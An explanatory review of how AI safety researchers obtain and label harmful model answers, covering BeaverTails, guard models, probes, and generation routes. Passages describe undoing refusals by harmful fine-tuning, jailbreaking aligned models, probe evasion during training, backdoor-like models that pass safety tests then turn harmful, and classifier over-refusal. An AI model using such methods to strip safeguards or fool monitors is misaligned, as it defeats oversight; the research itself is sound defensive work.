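# Sources of Harmful Text for AI Safety Research: Human-Labelled Datasets and Model-Generated Answers

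## What harmful text is used for, and who writes and labels it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text in reply to a request, or *prompt*. Developers train most of them to refuse or redirect harmful requests, and a model trained this way is called an *aligned model*. This training sometimes fails, and safety researchers need examples of the failures to study them and build defences. A *harmful answer* is a model's reply that contains content a stated safety policy forbids, such as abuse aimed at an ethnic group or working instructions for a theft. Policies differ, so the same reply can be harmful under one and acceptable under another.

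Researchers get harmful answers either by downloading an existing collection, such as the widely used *BeaverTails*, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) from Peking University, or by having current models write new ones. The two kinds of text differ in ways that are easy to miss, including who wrote them and who judged them harmful.

### Why harmful requests are not enough

Researchers usually need harmful replies as well as harmful requests, even though the requests are less dangerous to share, because it is hard to predict from a request what a given model will write back. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network. Another starts listing steps, and only that exchange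 contains anything harmful.

They then measured how often the label on a prompt matches the label on the reply. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven aligned open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and used another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. In their source datasets, 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious. Only 509 prompts, or 8.5%, drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, and 18 drew one from all seven. Across 41,944 exchanges, the two labels matched 50.46% of the time, barely better than chance.

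That last figure should not be generalized far. Nearly every reply was safe, so the agreement was bound to be close to the share of benign prompts in the pool, which was 47%. Also, about five in six of the "malicious" labels mark prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions but need not ask for anything a safety policy forbids. The variation between models is a more robust result. Of the 509 prompts, 159 drew an unsafe reply from exactly one model, and nobody could have predicted which one from a label on the prompt.

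A list of prompts doesn't show whether the answers are harmful. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that an innocent request can lead to harmful content if the model gives more than the user asked for, while a request for arson techniques can get an acceptable answer about how investigators examine fires.

### What researchers do with harmful answers

Harmful text has four main uses, the most direct of which is training and testing guard models. A *guard model* is a classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer is harmful, and developers run one beside the main model to stop harmful text from reaching the user. They train it on many labelled answers, then test it by counting its mistakes on labelled answers they held back. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, was trained on 584,575 English answers, about a third of them unsafe, and its test material includes 3,021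 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails.

The training of that guard suggests that the answers themselves matter. After a first round, it had mostly learned to judge the prompt. When Lenin and colleagues gave it a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, it got both right only 13.9% of the time. They then used models to write 106,043 more answers, including both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and retrained a copy of the guard on them. Blending the original guard with the retrained copy raised the average F1 (a score out of 100, lowered by both false alarms and misses) from 72.8 to 83.6 over six test sets.

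Developers also use harmful answers to teach a model what to avoid. A *preference pair* is two answers to one prompt, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with both measured against a fixed reference model. For safety training, the better answer should be safe and the worse one harmful.

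Existing preference datasets often don't pair a safe answer with an unsafe one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two popular datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it rated 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe, because "preferred" there means only the safer of the two. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, it rated 87.2% of the rejected answers safe, because people had marked them down for being unhelpful. These ratings come from one model applying one policy, but the details of that policy are unlikely to explain rates this high.

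Researchers also use harmful text to test whether safety training survives further training. Anyone who can download a model can *fine-tune* it, which means continuing its training on new text, and fine-tuning on harmful answers can undo its refusals. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack in *Representation Noising*, training a Llama 2 chat model on harmful answers from BeaverTails and scoring its replies before and after. The average harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.74 after 10,000 examples. A copy that had first received their proposed defence reached only 0.12.

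Later tests are less encouraging about defences in general. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, including five with other published defences, to nine kinds of tampering. On a different 0-to-1 harmfulness scale, every model scored above 0.74 after its most damaging attack. BeaverTails is still a standard source of attack text for such work. The experiments in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) drew 6,000 training examples from it.

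Researchers also use harmful answers to study a model's internals. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, and a *probe* is a small classifier that detects some property of the text from them. Fitting a probe for harmfulness takes both harmful and harmless text. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a team from Zurich and Tübingen fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign BeaverTails answers, then trained models with a penalty for activations that the probe classified as harmful. When the probe was fixed, the models' activations shifted to being classified as benign, but their behaviour remained harmful. When the team kept refitting the probe on the same labelled answers during training, the harmful behaviour fell too.

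Probes can also classify harmful text, as guard models do. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports an F1 of 82.7 on BeaverTails for a probe that reads one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. WildGuard, a guard model about 550 times the probe's size, scores 84.4.

### Who wrote the answer, and who labelled it

BeaverTails is a human-annotated dataset, but a language model wrote the harmful text that a guard model has to recognise. Ji and colleagues gave the questions to Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model, which wrote several replies to each, and more than 70 paid crowdworkers then labelled the results. Many of the questions came from a set of human-written prompts that Anthropic had released earlier.

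"Human-annotated" therefore settles only one of two questions. It tells you who labelled an answer and leaves open who wrote it.

Ordinary aligned models make poor writers for this purpose. The seven that Mishra and colleagues tested produced 1,535 harmful answers in 41,944 attempts. Dataset builders turn instead to one of three sources:

- A *weakly aligned model* follows instructions but has had little or no safety training. Alpaca-7B is one.
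- An *uncensored model* is one whose safety training somebody removed or deliberately left out. The Dolphin family of open models is an example.
- A jailbroken aligned model has normal safety training, and a *jailbreak* is an input or intervention that makes it answer a request it would normally refuse.

The labeller can be a person or a *judge*, which is a model that labels answers. Many projects divide the labelling between people and judges.

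Two other datasets mix human and model labelling. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) built WildGuardMix by giving each prompt to a group of models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B Instruct and three Dolphin models, with an instruction to comply or refuse. Some of the prompts used jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations. GPT-4 checked the labels on these answers in the training set, while three people labelled each prompt-answer pair in the test set. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) took most of the answers for Aegis 2.0 from Mistral-7B-v0.1, which complied with many harmful requests, and added 5,200 refusals from the safer Gemma 2 27B. People labelled each conversation as a whole. If they voted "unsafe", a jury of three models decided whether the answer itself was unsafe.

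| Dataset | Who wrote the answers? | Who labelled them? |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | A weakly aligned model (Alpaca-7B) | People |
| Aegis 2.0 | A weakly aligned model (Mistral-7B-v0.1), plus an aligned model for extra refusals | Both: people for the conversation, three judges for the answer |
| WildGuardMix | Uncensored models (Dolphin) and aligned models, some of them answering jailbreak prompts | Both: a judge (GPT-4) for the training set, people for the test set |

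Both existing and newly generated text can be labelled by people or by automated judges. For *SecureBreak* (2026), for example, researchers gave language models harmful questions from an existing benchmark and had two annotators label every reply by hand.

### Labelling a prompt, an answer or a pair

Datasets also differ in what they label. A label can describe the request alone, the reply, or both together. Most of these datasets label a *prompt–answer pair*, which is one request and one reply to it.

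If the model refuses the Wi-Fi question and suggests asking the neighbour, prompt labelling still marks the example unsafe, because somebody asked how to get into another person's network and the label doesn't depend on the answer. Pair labelling, as BeaverTails does it, marks the same example safe. The crowdworkers' instructions explain that a question may itself be unsafe but that a well-aimed answer "can remove the risk", which Ji and colleagues call risk neutralization.

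Answer labelling also marks a refusal as "safe", since it contains nothing forbidden. It differs from pair labelling mainly on short replies. In one example from the BeaverTails instructions, the model replies "I agree!" to a bigoted claim. The reply is harmless on its own, but the pair is clearly unsafe. The distinction is less clear in practice, because whoever labels an answer can usually see the prompt. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, reads the prompt as context but judges only the reply.

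Datasets also differ in how they label pairs. Aegis 2.0 labellers could mark a whole conversation unsafe because of the request, even when the model had refused, which is why Ghosh and colleagues needed their jury. The refused Wi-Fi question could therefore be safe in BeaverTails and unsafe in the conversation labels of Aegis 2.0 without any labeller making a mistake. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a method for applying written safety policies to model output, traces many of its disagreements with BeaverTails labels to this mismatch. Anyone who merges two such datasets without checking how each was labelled will train on contradictory labels.

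Similar scores on two datasets can measure different tasks. The probe that Khatri and colleagues built scores 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0, but they note that the first score is for harmful responses and the second is for harmful prompts.

WildGuardMix avoids some of this by labelling separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the model refused. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a program), a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so the refusal label is needed to distinguish them. A pair label is also called an "exchange-level label". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses these labels to train probes that monitor a reply as the model writes it.

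### Labels, coverage, length and contamination

Four properties determine whether a collection of harmful answers suits a given use, and reused text differs from newly generated text in all four.

The labels have to be right, whoever made them. One way to check them is to audit the dataset again and compute its *flip rate*, the share of labels that the later audit reverses. A high flip rate can mean that the original labelling was careless, or that the auditors applied a different policy or labelled a different unit.

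Coverage is the range of harms and styles in the text. Style matters because every model's writing has a *generator fingerprint*, stylistic regularities that reveal which model wrote it. If one model wrote all the harmful examples and another wrote all the safe ones, a guard can score well by telling the two models apart. Lenin and colleagues avoid this by taking both texts in each matched pair from the same model.

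Length matters partly because a guard trained on brief replies may perform poorly on long ones. It also matters because of the *onset*, the point in an answer where harmful content begins. The onset may be the first word, or it may come after a caveat and several harmless paragraphs. A guard that has to cut off a reply midway needs examples of both.

*Contamination* occurs when text ends up in training data and distorts a later test or teaches a model unwanted behaviour. As a precaution, *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses BeaverTails for harmful fine-tuning and safety evaluation, and PKU-SafeRLHF only for training the reference models that its defence relies on. But the two datasets come from related projects that share several authors, so using separate datasets may not guarantee that the text is independent.

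## The case for human-labelled answers from weakly aligned models

The simplest way to collect harmful answers is to put provocative questions to a model that never learned to refuse them, then pay people to judge what it writes. Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails this way and published it at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. Their paper is detailed enough to show the method's appeal to researchers and its drawbacks.

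### How the dataset came together

The questions came from two earlier collections: Anthropic's red-team dataset, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies to find its weaknesses, and Safety-Prompts, from a project that assessed the safety of Chinese language models. Both contain conversations, so Ji and colleagues kept only the opening question of each and added context where a question was too terse. This gave them more than 28,000 prompts, averaging about 14 words. Keeping only first turns makes every example self-contained, but it leaves out any harm that builds up over a conversation.

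Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, then answered each chosen question several times. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking it at random from candidates with different probabilities. To make these picks unusually varied, the team set the *temperature* to 1.5, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance than usual. To keep the text coherent, they let the model choose only from the 30 most likely tokens, and only from the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Answers could run to 512 tokens, though most were far shorter. With settings like these, the same question can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next.

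The labelling was more difficult. AIJet Data, a data-labelling company, tested about 200 candidates and selected 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. At first, each annotator judged the safety of an exchange and ranked the answers in a single pass. The researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. They and the annotators disagreed about what makes a reply to a harmful question harmless, such as whether a factual mistake counts as harm or how a chatbot should discuss gun control. Separating the safety judgements from the ranking raised agreement in the quality checks by about 15%.

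In the first stage, annotators check a prompt–answer pair against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drug abuse, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexually explicit and adult content
- controversial topics and politics
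- misinformation about ethics, laws and safety
- terrorism and organized crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A pair is labelled "safe" only if it poses no risk in any of the 14 categories. Some categories are narrower than their names suggest. Misinformation counts only if it touches on safety, law or morality, so a reply that confuses the events of 6 January 2021 in Washington with a Ukrainian election counts as safe under the instructions.

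In the second stage, an annotator sees one prompt with several labelled answers and ranks them twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The helpfulness ranking deliberately ignores law and morality, so a thorough reply to a question about making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. Safe answers must rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness, and annotators can flag a first-stage label that looks wrong. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the data from the batches AIJet had checked and required 90% agreement before accepting them.

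### What the headline number counts

Ji and colleagues released the data in two versions.

| | BeaverTails-30k | BeaverTails-330k |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | 7,774 | 16,851 |
| Distinct prompt–answer pairs | 30,207 | 99,734 |
| Safety annotations | 30,207 | 333,963 |
| Annotations per pair | 1 | 3.34 on average |
| Share labelled unsafe | 57.32% | 55.36% |
| Comparisons between two answers, for each ranking | 30,144 | 361,903 |

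The larger version contains 333,963 annotations of 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, because about 3.3 people labelled each pair on average. The paper's abstract gives 333,963 as the number of pairs, and later work repeats this, including the dataset description by Rosati and colleagues. The pairs cover 16,851 prompts, or roughly 5.9 answers per prompt. If the unsafe share is about the same among distinct pairs as among annotations, the dataset holds something like 55,000 different harmful answers.

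That is still a large collection. The repeated labels are useful because a researcher can take a majority vote or keep only the pairs on which all the labellers agreed. But someone who treats each row as a new example will train on the same text several times, sometimes with contradictory labels.

### What its makers trained on it

Ji and colleagues ran their own experiments on the smaller version, starting with a guard model that reads the question and the answer together. To test it, they put 140 new red-team prompts, ten per category, to four models of the time: Alpaca-7B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The guard, GPT-4 and human annotators then judged the replies and largely agreed. The Alpaca models came out as the least safe, and Vicuna did about as well as GPT-3.5. GPT-4's judgements were closer to the human annotators' than the guard's were. Disagreement was greatest over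 the Alpaca models' replies, which is a minor concern because all the answers in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B.

The same exchanges showed the limits of two widely used moderation services. Google's Perspective API gave low harm scores to Alpaca replies about terrorism and drugs that the guard, GPT-4 and the annotators all labelled harmful. It also flagged harmless GPT-3.5 replies, apparently because the questions contained explicit words. OpenAI's Moderation API handled context better but found no harm in several categories, including privacy violation, where the guard, GPT-4 and the annotators unanimously flagged at least half of the Alpaca pairs.

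The guard, now known as BeaverDam, still does well on BeaverTails, the dataset it was trained on. In a comparison that Khatri and colleagues reprint from the WildGuard paper, it has an F1 of 89.9 on BeaverTails, against 86.1 for GPT-4. Some of that lead probably comes from learning the habits of the annotators who also labelled the test data.

The other experiments used the two rankings. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that a separate scoring model rates highly. Ji and colleagues trained two scoring models, both starting from Alpaca-7B. The *reward model*, R, scores helpfulness. For every two ranked answers, training raises σ(R(preferred) − R(other)), where σ turns any number into a probability. The *cost model*, C, is trained in the same way to give the more harmful answer the higher score. A second term in its training objective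 pushes the cost above zero for answers labelled unsafe and below zero for answers labelled safe. The cost model can therefore rank two harmful answers and classify a single answer as safe or unsafe.

On a held-out tenth of the data, the reward model matched the annotators' choice 78.13% of the time. The cost model matched their choice of the safer answer 74.37% of the time and scored answers on the correct side of zero 95.62% of the time.

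The team then used both scorers to retrain Alpaca-7B, in a procedure they call Safe RLHF. Training minimizes the average of −R + λC, where λ is the weight on safety. λ rises while the average cost is above zero and falls while it is below, so the team didn't have to fix the trade-off between helpfulness and safety in advance. GPT-4 compared the answers of the retrained model and of four variants with those of the original Alpaca-7B.

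| Training method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF with the cost model | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Same algorithm, with the highest of 14 category scores as the cost | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Same algorithm, with the average of 14 category scores as the cost | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| Simpler RLHF, with one combined ranking by the same annotation team | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Simpler RLHF on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data | 64.93% | 66.21% |

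The first three rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the source of the cost. The model evidently learned something from rankings of harmfulness that it did not learn from category flags. One reason, Ji and colleagues suggest, is that an answer in three categories isn't necessarily worse than an answer in one.

They also credit the separate rankings for the gap between Safe RLHF and the combined ranking. This is plausible, but those two rows also use different algorithms. The last two rows share an algorithm and differ by less than three points, so BeaverTails did little better than Anthropic's older data when the annotators merged helpfulness and harmlessness into one ranking. The advantage seems to come from ranking the two separately and using an algorithm that can exploit this. All five results also depend on GPT-4's judgement and on a baseline that was easy to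 beat.

### Why researchers still use it

A weakly aligned model is useful mainly because it has no safeguards to break. The seven aligned models that Mishra and colleagues tested wrote harmful answers in fewer than 4% of attempts, while annotators marked more than half of Alpaca-7B's answers as unsafe. The prompts were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Sampling without a jailbreak also avoids a possible bias. A jailbreak may work on some topics and fail on others, in which case the collected answers partly reflect where one model's safety training is weak. Alpaca-7B had little safety training that could distort the sample in this way.

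A second advantage is that the same model wrote the safe and unsafe answers, often to the same question, so a guard can't tell them apart by which model wrote them. Such pairs are also useful for training a model to correct harmful text. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, trained small add-on modules that rewrite a harmful answer, and another module that selects which kind of harm to correct. Each training example needs a prompt, a harmful answer and a safe answer as its correction. They took the BeaverTails prompts that had both kinds of answer and combined each prompt's harmful and safe answers in all possible pairs, which produced 17,057 training examples. Rosati and colleagues had earlier extracted 18,106 unsafe answers with safe counterparts for their defence against harmful fine-tuning.

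Campbell and colleagues replaced all the original labels with ones from a guard model, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, because their criteria for harm were different. That counts against the idea that human labels make the dataset valuable. For this use, the answers mattered more, along with the rough sorting into safe and unsafe that made the pairing possible.

The human judgements matter for other uses, especially because they cover the whole exchange. A guard trained on labelled question-answer pairs can let the model try again until it produces an acceptable answer, whereas a guard that checks only the question has to turn the user away if the question seems dangerous. Ji and colleagues proposed using their guard to allow such retries. BeaverTails also remains a common test for guards. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a guard trained on WildGuard's data, uses it as one of four benchmarks for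 classifying answers.

Beyond safety filters, researchers have used the separate rankings to study how to train a model towards conflicting goals. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained small Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, adjusting each update so that improving on one goal would not worsen performance on the other. They call the task BeaverTails, but the preference labels come from a related dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The study is good evidence that people still want data in this format, but weaker evidence that they want Alpaca-7B's answers.

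Finally, a fixed public dataset lets researchers compare their results. This matters most in work on harmful fine-tuning, where a defence can look strong because researchers tested it against a mild attack. The defence in *Antibody* (2026) uses 4,972 BeaverTails samples to align the model, 4,986 harmful ones to poison the later fine-tuning data, and 699 malicious questions to measure the damage. Eight months later, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used BeaverTails subsets of the same sizes. Its defence trains a model before release so that an attacker's first steps of harmful fine-tuning achieve little, and computing those steps requires harmful answers. The paper also used the BeaverTails team's moderation model as the judge.

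Two tables of results labelled "BeaverTails" may describe different experiments, though, so comparing them may not be fair. *Antibody* notes that other studies take both their alignment data and their attack data from the subset that Rosati and colleagues made.

### The people who read the answers

Ji and colleagues paid AIJet above the market rate to label the text, and estimate that the annotators earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times Beijing's minimum wage of $3.55. The annotators worked eight hours a day, five days a week. A university committee reviewed the project. In their paragraph on fair labour, Ji and colleagues cover pay and hours but not the effects of reading harmful material full time.

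Those effects can be serious. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) summarizes research showing that some content moderators developed symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder, at rates comparable to those of emergency responders. These moderators reviewed child sexual abuse material, so the finding may not apply to short texts, many of them about much milder subjects. *Organization Matters* (2025) offers closer evidence from interviews with red-teamers, whose work often includes labelling harmful outputs. They consistently said that their employers failed to acknowledge the psychological toll, which was worst for those who handled images and video.

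Having a weakly aligned model write the answers spares annotators from red-teaming, in which people have to play malicious users to draw out bad replies. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) links some of the harm to that work. The BeaverTails annotators only read and judged the answers, but the dataset still depended on other people who had already played malicious users for Anthropic.

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a review of two decades of language research, recommends reducing the harm to labellers by limiting their daily exposure, giving them a clear right to opt out, providing mental-health support, and spreading difficult material across a team. An eight-hour day of labelling is hard to reconcile with limits on daily exposure.

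The work annotators have already done is a reason to reuse their labels. Downloading an existing dataset exposes no new team to the material, while a new collection would need labels from either another group of readers or an automated judge whose mistakes somebody has to check.

### Whose judgement the labels reflect

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that this may narrow the preferences in the data. The hiring process probably narrowed them further, because candidates had to agree with the researchers on nine out of ten answers. This requirement makes the labels more consistent but screens out people who see harm differently.

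Some of the instructions also reflect a particular view of what is dangerous. The notes on violence and crime group arson and street shootings with encouraging people to take part in demonstrations. Strong political opinions count as unsafe, and a safe answer should normally stay neutral and present both sides. A developer elsewhere might reasonably reject both rules. More diverse annotators would not have fixed this if they had followed the same instructions.

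The effect of annotators' backgrounds depends on the subject. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the group that a text targets with ratings by outsiders, and found statistically significant differences. In content about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish communities, outsiders often saw harm that group members did not, but in content about Asian people they more often missed it. These differences are directly relevant to the categories for hate speech and discrimination.

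The evidence is weaker for chatbot safety more broadly. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) examined a safety dataset with 123 ratings for every item. The raters agreed poorly, with a coefficient of 0.24 where 1 is complete agreement, but their demographics did little to predict their ratings. A more varied team might therefore have produced more disagreement without a clear pattern for researchers to correct. The practical remedy is to keep the text and apply a different policy to it, as Campbell and colleagues did.

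### The licence and the age of the writer

BeaverTails has a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which lets people share and adapt the data with credit, but only for non-commercial purposes. Academic researchers can work within these terms, but a company that wants to train the guard for a paid product would need permission or another dataset. It could reuse the original questions, since Anthropic's set has an MIT licence and Safety-Prompts has an Apache 2.0 licence, and both permit commercial use. It would then have to produce and label new answers, which is the expensive part.

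The licence also can't prevent misuse. Ji and colleagues concede that someone could use the data to train a harmful assistant, and researchers who study harmful fine-tuning do this under controlled conditions. The individual answers are less worrying. The shoplifting reply that Ji and colleagues print as an example is generic advice that would occur to most people.

That blandness points to the most serious objection, which is that Alpaca-7B dates from early 2023. A guard deployed now has to judge far more capable models, whose harmful answers can be longer, more accurate and more technical. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues), a newer collection from the same group, provides 265,000 prompt–answer pairs with 19 harm categories and three severity levels. It only partly meets the objection, because models from the Llama family wrote the answers and Alpaca-7B is itself a fine-tuned LLaMA.

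The age of the model that wrote the answers matters for some uses but not others. Research on harmful fine-tuning needs answers that can undo a model's refusals, and the attack by Rosati and colleagues showed that Alpaca-7B's are good enough. They don't have to be expert, because the attack works by training the model to comply. But a guard model that must recognise detailed, technically competent harmful answers from a 2026 model is unlikely to learn to do so from the answers of a small model that seldom had the knowledge to write them.

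## The case for generating harmful answers with current models

A current model could write the detailed answers that Alpaca-7B could not, but developers train most current models to refuse. Only 1,535 (3.66%) of the 41,944 replies that Mishra and colleagues collected for their mixed pool of prompts were harmful. At that rate, collecting 10,000 harmful answers would require generating about 273,000 replies and finding the harmful ones.

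The number of replies needed depends heavily on the model. Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 6.19%, so collecting 10,000 harmful answers would take roughly 667,000 replies from Qwen or 162,000 from Gemma. The number also depends on the prompts, nearly half of which were benign. Using only the prompts labelled malicious would still take more than 140,000 replies, because at least 93% of the replies to them were safe.

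A better list of prompts could probably produce more harmful answers, since only 520 of the 6,000 prompts are plainly harmful instructions. However, the seven models have at most 27 billion parameters each, and the larger commercial models, which the team did not test, may refuse more often.

The count also depends on an automated judge. To check it, two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs, 150 from each model. They agreed with each other on 92.57% of the pairs, and the judge agreed with one of them on 95.43% and with the other on 92.57%. By that standard, the judge did as well as a third annotator would have. But the two people disagreed about where harm starts. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103, while the judge marked 163. Harmful answers would be even rarer by the second annotator's standard.

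### Ways round the scarcity

Researchers have four main ways to raise the yield, and they differ in the access they require and in the text they produce.

One way to generate harmful answers is to jailbreak an aligned model. Some jailbreaks need only the ability to send the model a message, while others need its output probabilities or its weights. None works every time, so a guard model or a judge has to screen the results. In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) trained Alpaca and Mistral-7B on preference pairs built from jailbroken answers. This cut the average harmful rate from about 37% to 8% for Alpaca and from 35% to 17% for Mistral-7B, with almost no change on general benchmarks.

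However, a jailbreak can make the text less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. These jailbreaks were of a kind that evades classifiers, and others may reduce accuracy less. Still, anyone who jailbreaks a strong model for its expertise should check that its answers remain accurate.

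A *base model*, the version of a model from before its instruction and safety training, has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used base models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* because the aligned versions would not give the harmful answers the team needed. This method requires the base model's weights, which some developers publish alongside the finished model. It also takes extra work, because a base model is built to continue text and doesn't reliably write a coherent or harmful reply. The team wrote unsafe examples by hand to show the model what they wanted, then used the guard model Llama Guard to discard safe answers, keeping 1,000 harmful prompt–answer pairs.

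Those 1,000 well-filtered pairs were enough for Bakman and colleagues to train models that pass safety tests but turn harmful after one further training step on ordinary data. On a scale where 5 is the most harmful score, GPT-4o-mini rated their modified Llama 3.2 3B's replies to a common set of harmful requests at 1.03 on average before that step and 4.87 after it.

Another option is to fine-tune an aligned model until it complies, which requires some harmful text and access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAligner*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmful examples from earlier work and then had it answer 1,171 harmful questions from six public datasets. GPT-4 wrote safe answers to the same questions. The team checked both sets of answers by hand and kept 628 questions. The harmful answers averaged about 180 to 270 tokens, depending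 on the topic, and the safe ones about 15 to 21, so a guard trained on this data could score well just by measuring length.

Downloading an uncensored model avoids most of this work, because somebody else has already removed the safety training. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original repositories of these models and 8,164 redistributed copies, and cites a 2025 analysis by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. At that rate, 10,000 compliant answers would take about 13,500 requests. That is far fewer than the 273,000 above, although the comparison isn't fair, since these requests were all unsafe and a compliant answer isn't always a harmful one.

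The output still needs filtering. The models are also less varied than the number of repositories suggests. In the same 2025 analysis, 5% of the producers accounted for 60% of the models. Many uncensored models are modified copies of the same few open-weight models, so their answers may be similar.

Large AI companies can also generate harmful answers by training a *helpful-only model*, which learns to be as useful as possible without learning to avoid harm. Outsiders rarely have access to such a model, but the best-documented project of this kind started with one.

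### Generating data from a written policy

All four routes supply answers, but none of them determines which questions to ask. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated both the questions and the answers from a written policy, which they call a constitution. They wanted to stop people from using Anthropic's Claude models to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

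The constitution lists, in plain language, what the model may and may not discuss. The chemical-weapons version allows the model to explain high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, but not to help someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes requests covering all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. To add variety, the team translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some as jailbreak attempts. They also mix in ordinary harmless text from other sources so the classifiers learn what normal use looks like.

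The allowed categories are as important as the forbidden ones. Without them, a classifier can learn to flag any mention of chemistry. Sharma and colleagues describe the allowed categories as essential for limiting needless refusals.

They trained two classifiers on this data, one for requests and one for answers, and tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could defeat it. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. To win, they had to find a single jailbreak that would make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 submitted reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

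That result sounds better than it is, because the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that refuses that much will stop many attacks whatever its training data. The improved version is better evidence, because it blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, against 14% for the same model without classifiers, and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

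Models also wrote many of the attacks in that automated test and graded the replies, so the test may resemble the training data more than real attacks would. But two of the comparisons suggest that the generated data was useful. Classifiers trained on more of it caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. The trained classifiers also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, when it was prompted to classify using instructions and 32 of the training examples.

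*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the later systems, trained on data generated in the same way. People again tried to break each one. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
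| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a cheaper classifier screening first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe screening first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The table shows that generated data can support a filter that works at commercial scale and rarely gets in the way of ordinary users. It doesn't show that the data got better, because the improvement down the table came from changes to the classifiers. The last three systems are also hard to rank on so few vulnerabilities. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The team also suggests that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers, which implies that generated text doesn't fully capture what people write.

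The same data can serve several projects. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used an early version of the data, about 70,000 prompts written by Claude 3.5 models, to train detectors that take less compute to run. Half of the prompts were requests for information about biological weapons and half were harmless. A large model with only its last layer retrained slightly outperformed a separate classifier that took about a quarter as much compute to run as the large model. The experiment used only prompts, so it provides little evidence about generated answers.

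All of this evidence concerns weapons, where a policy can define fairly clearly what counts as harmful. Hateful or manipulative text is harder to define, and a generator may apply a vague rule in unintended ways.

### A broader test with a smaller guard
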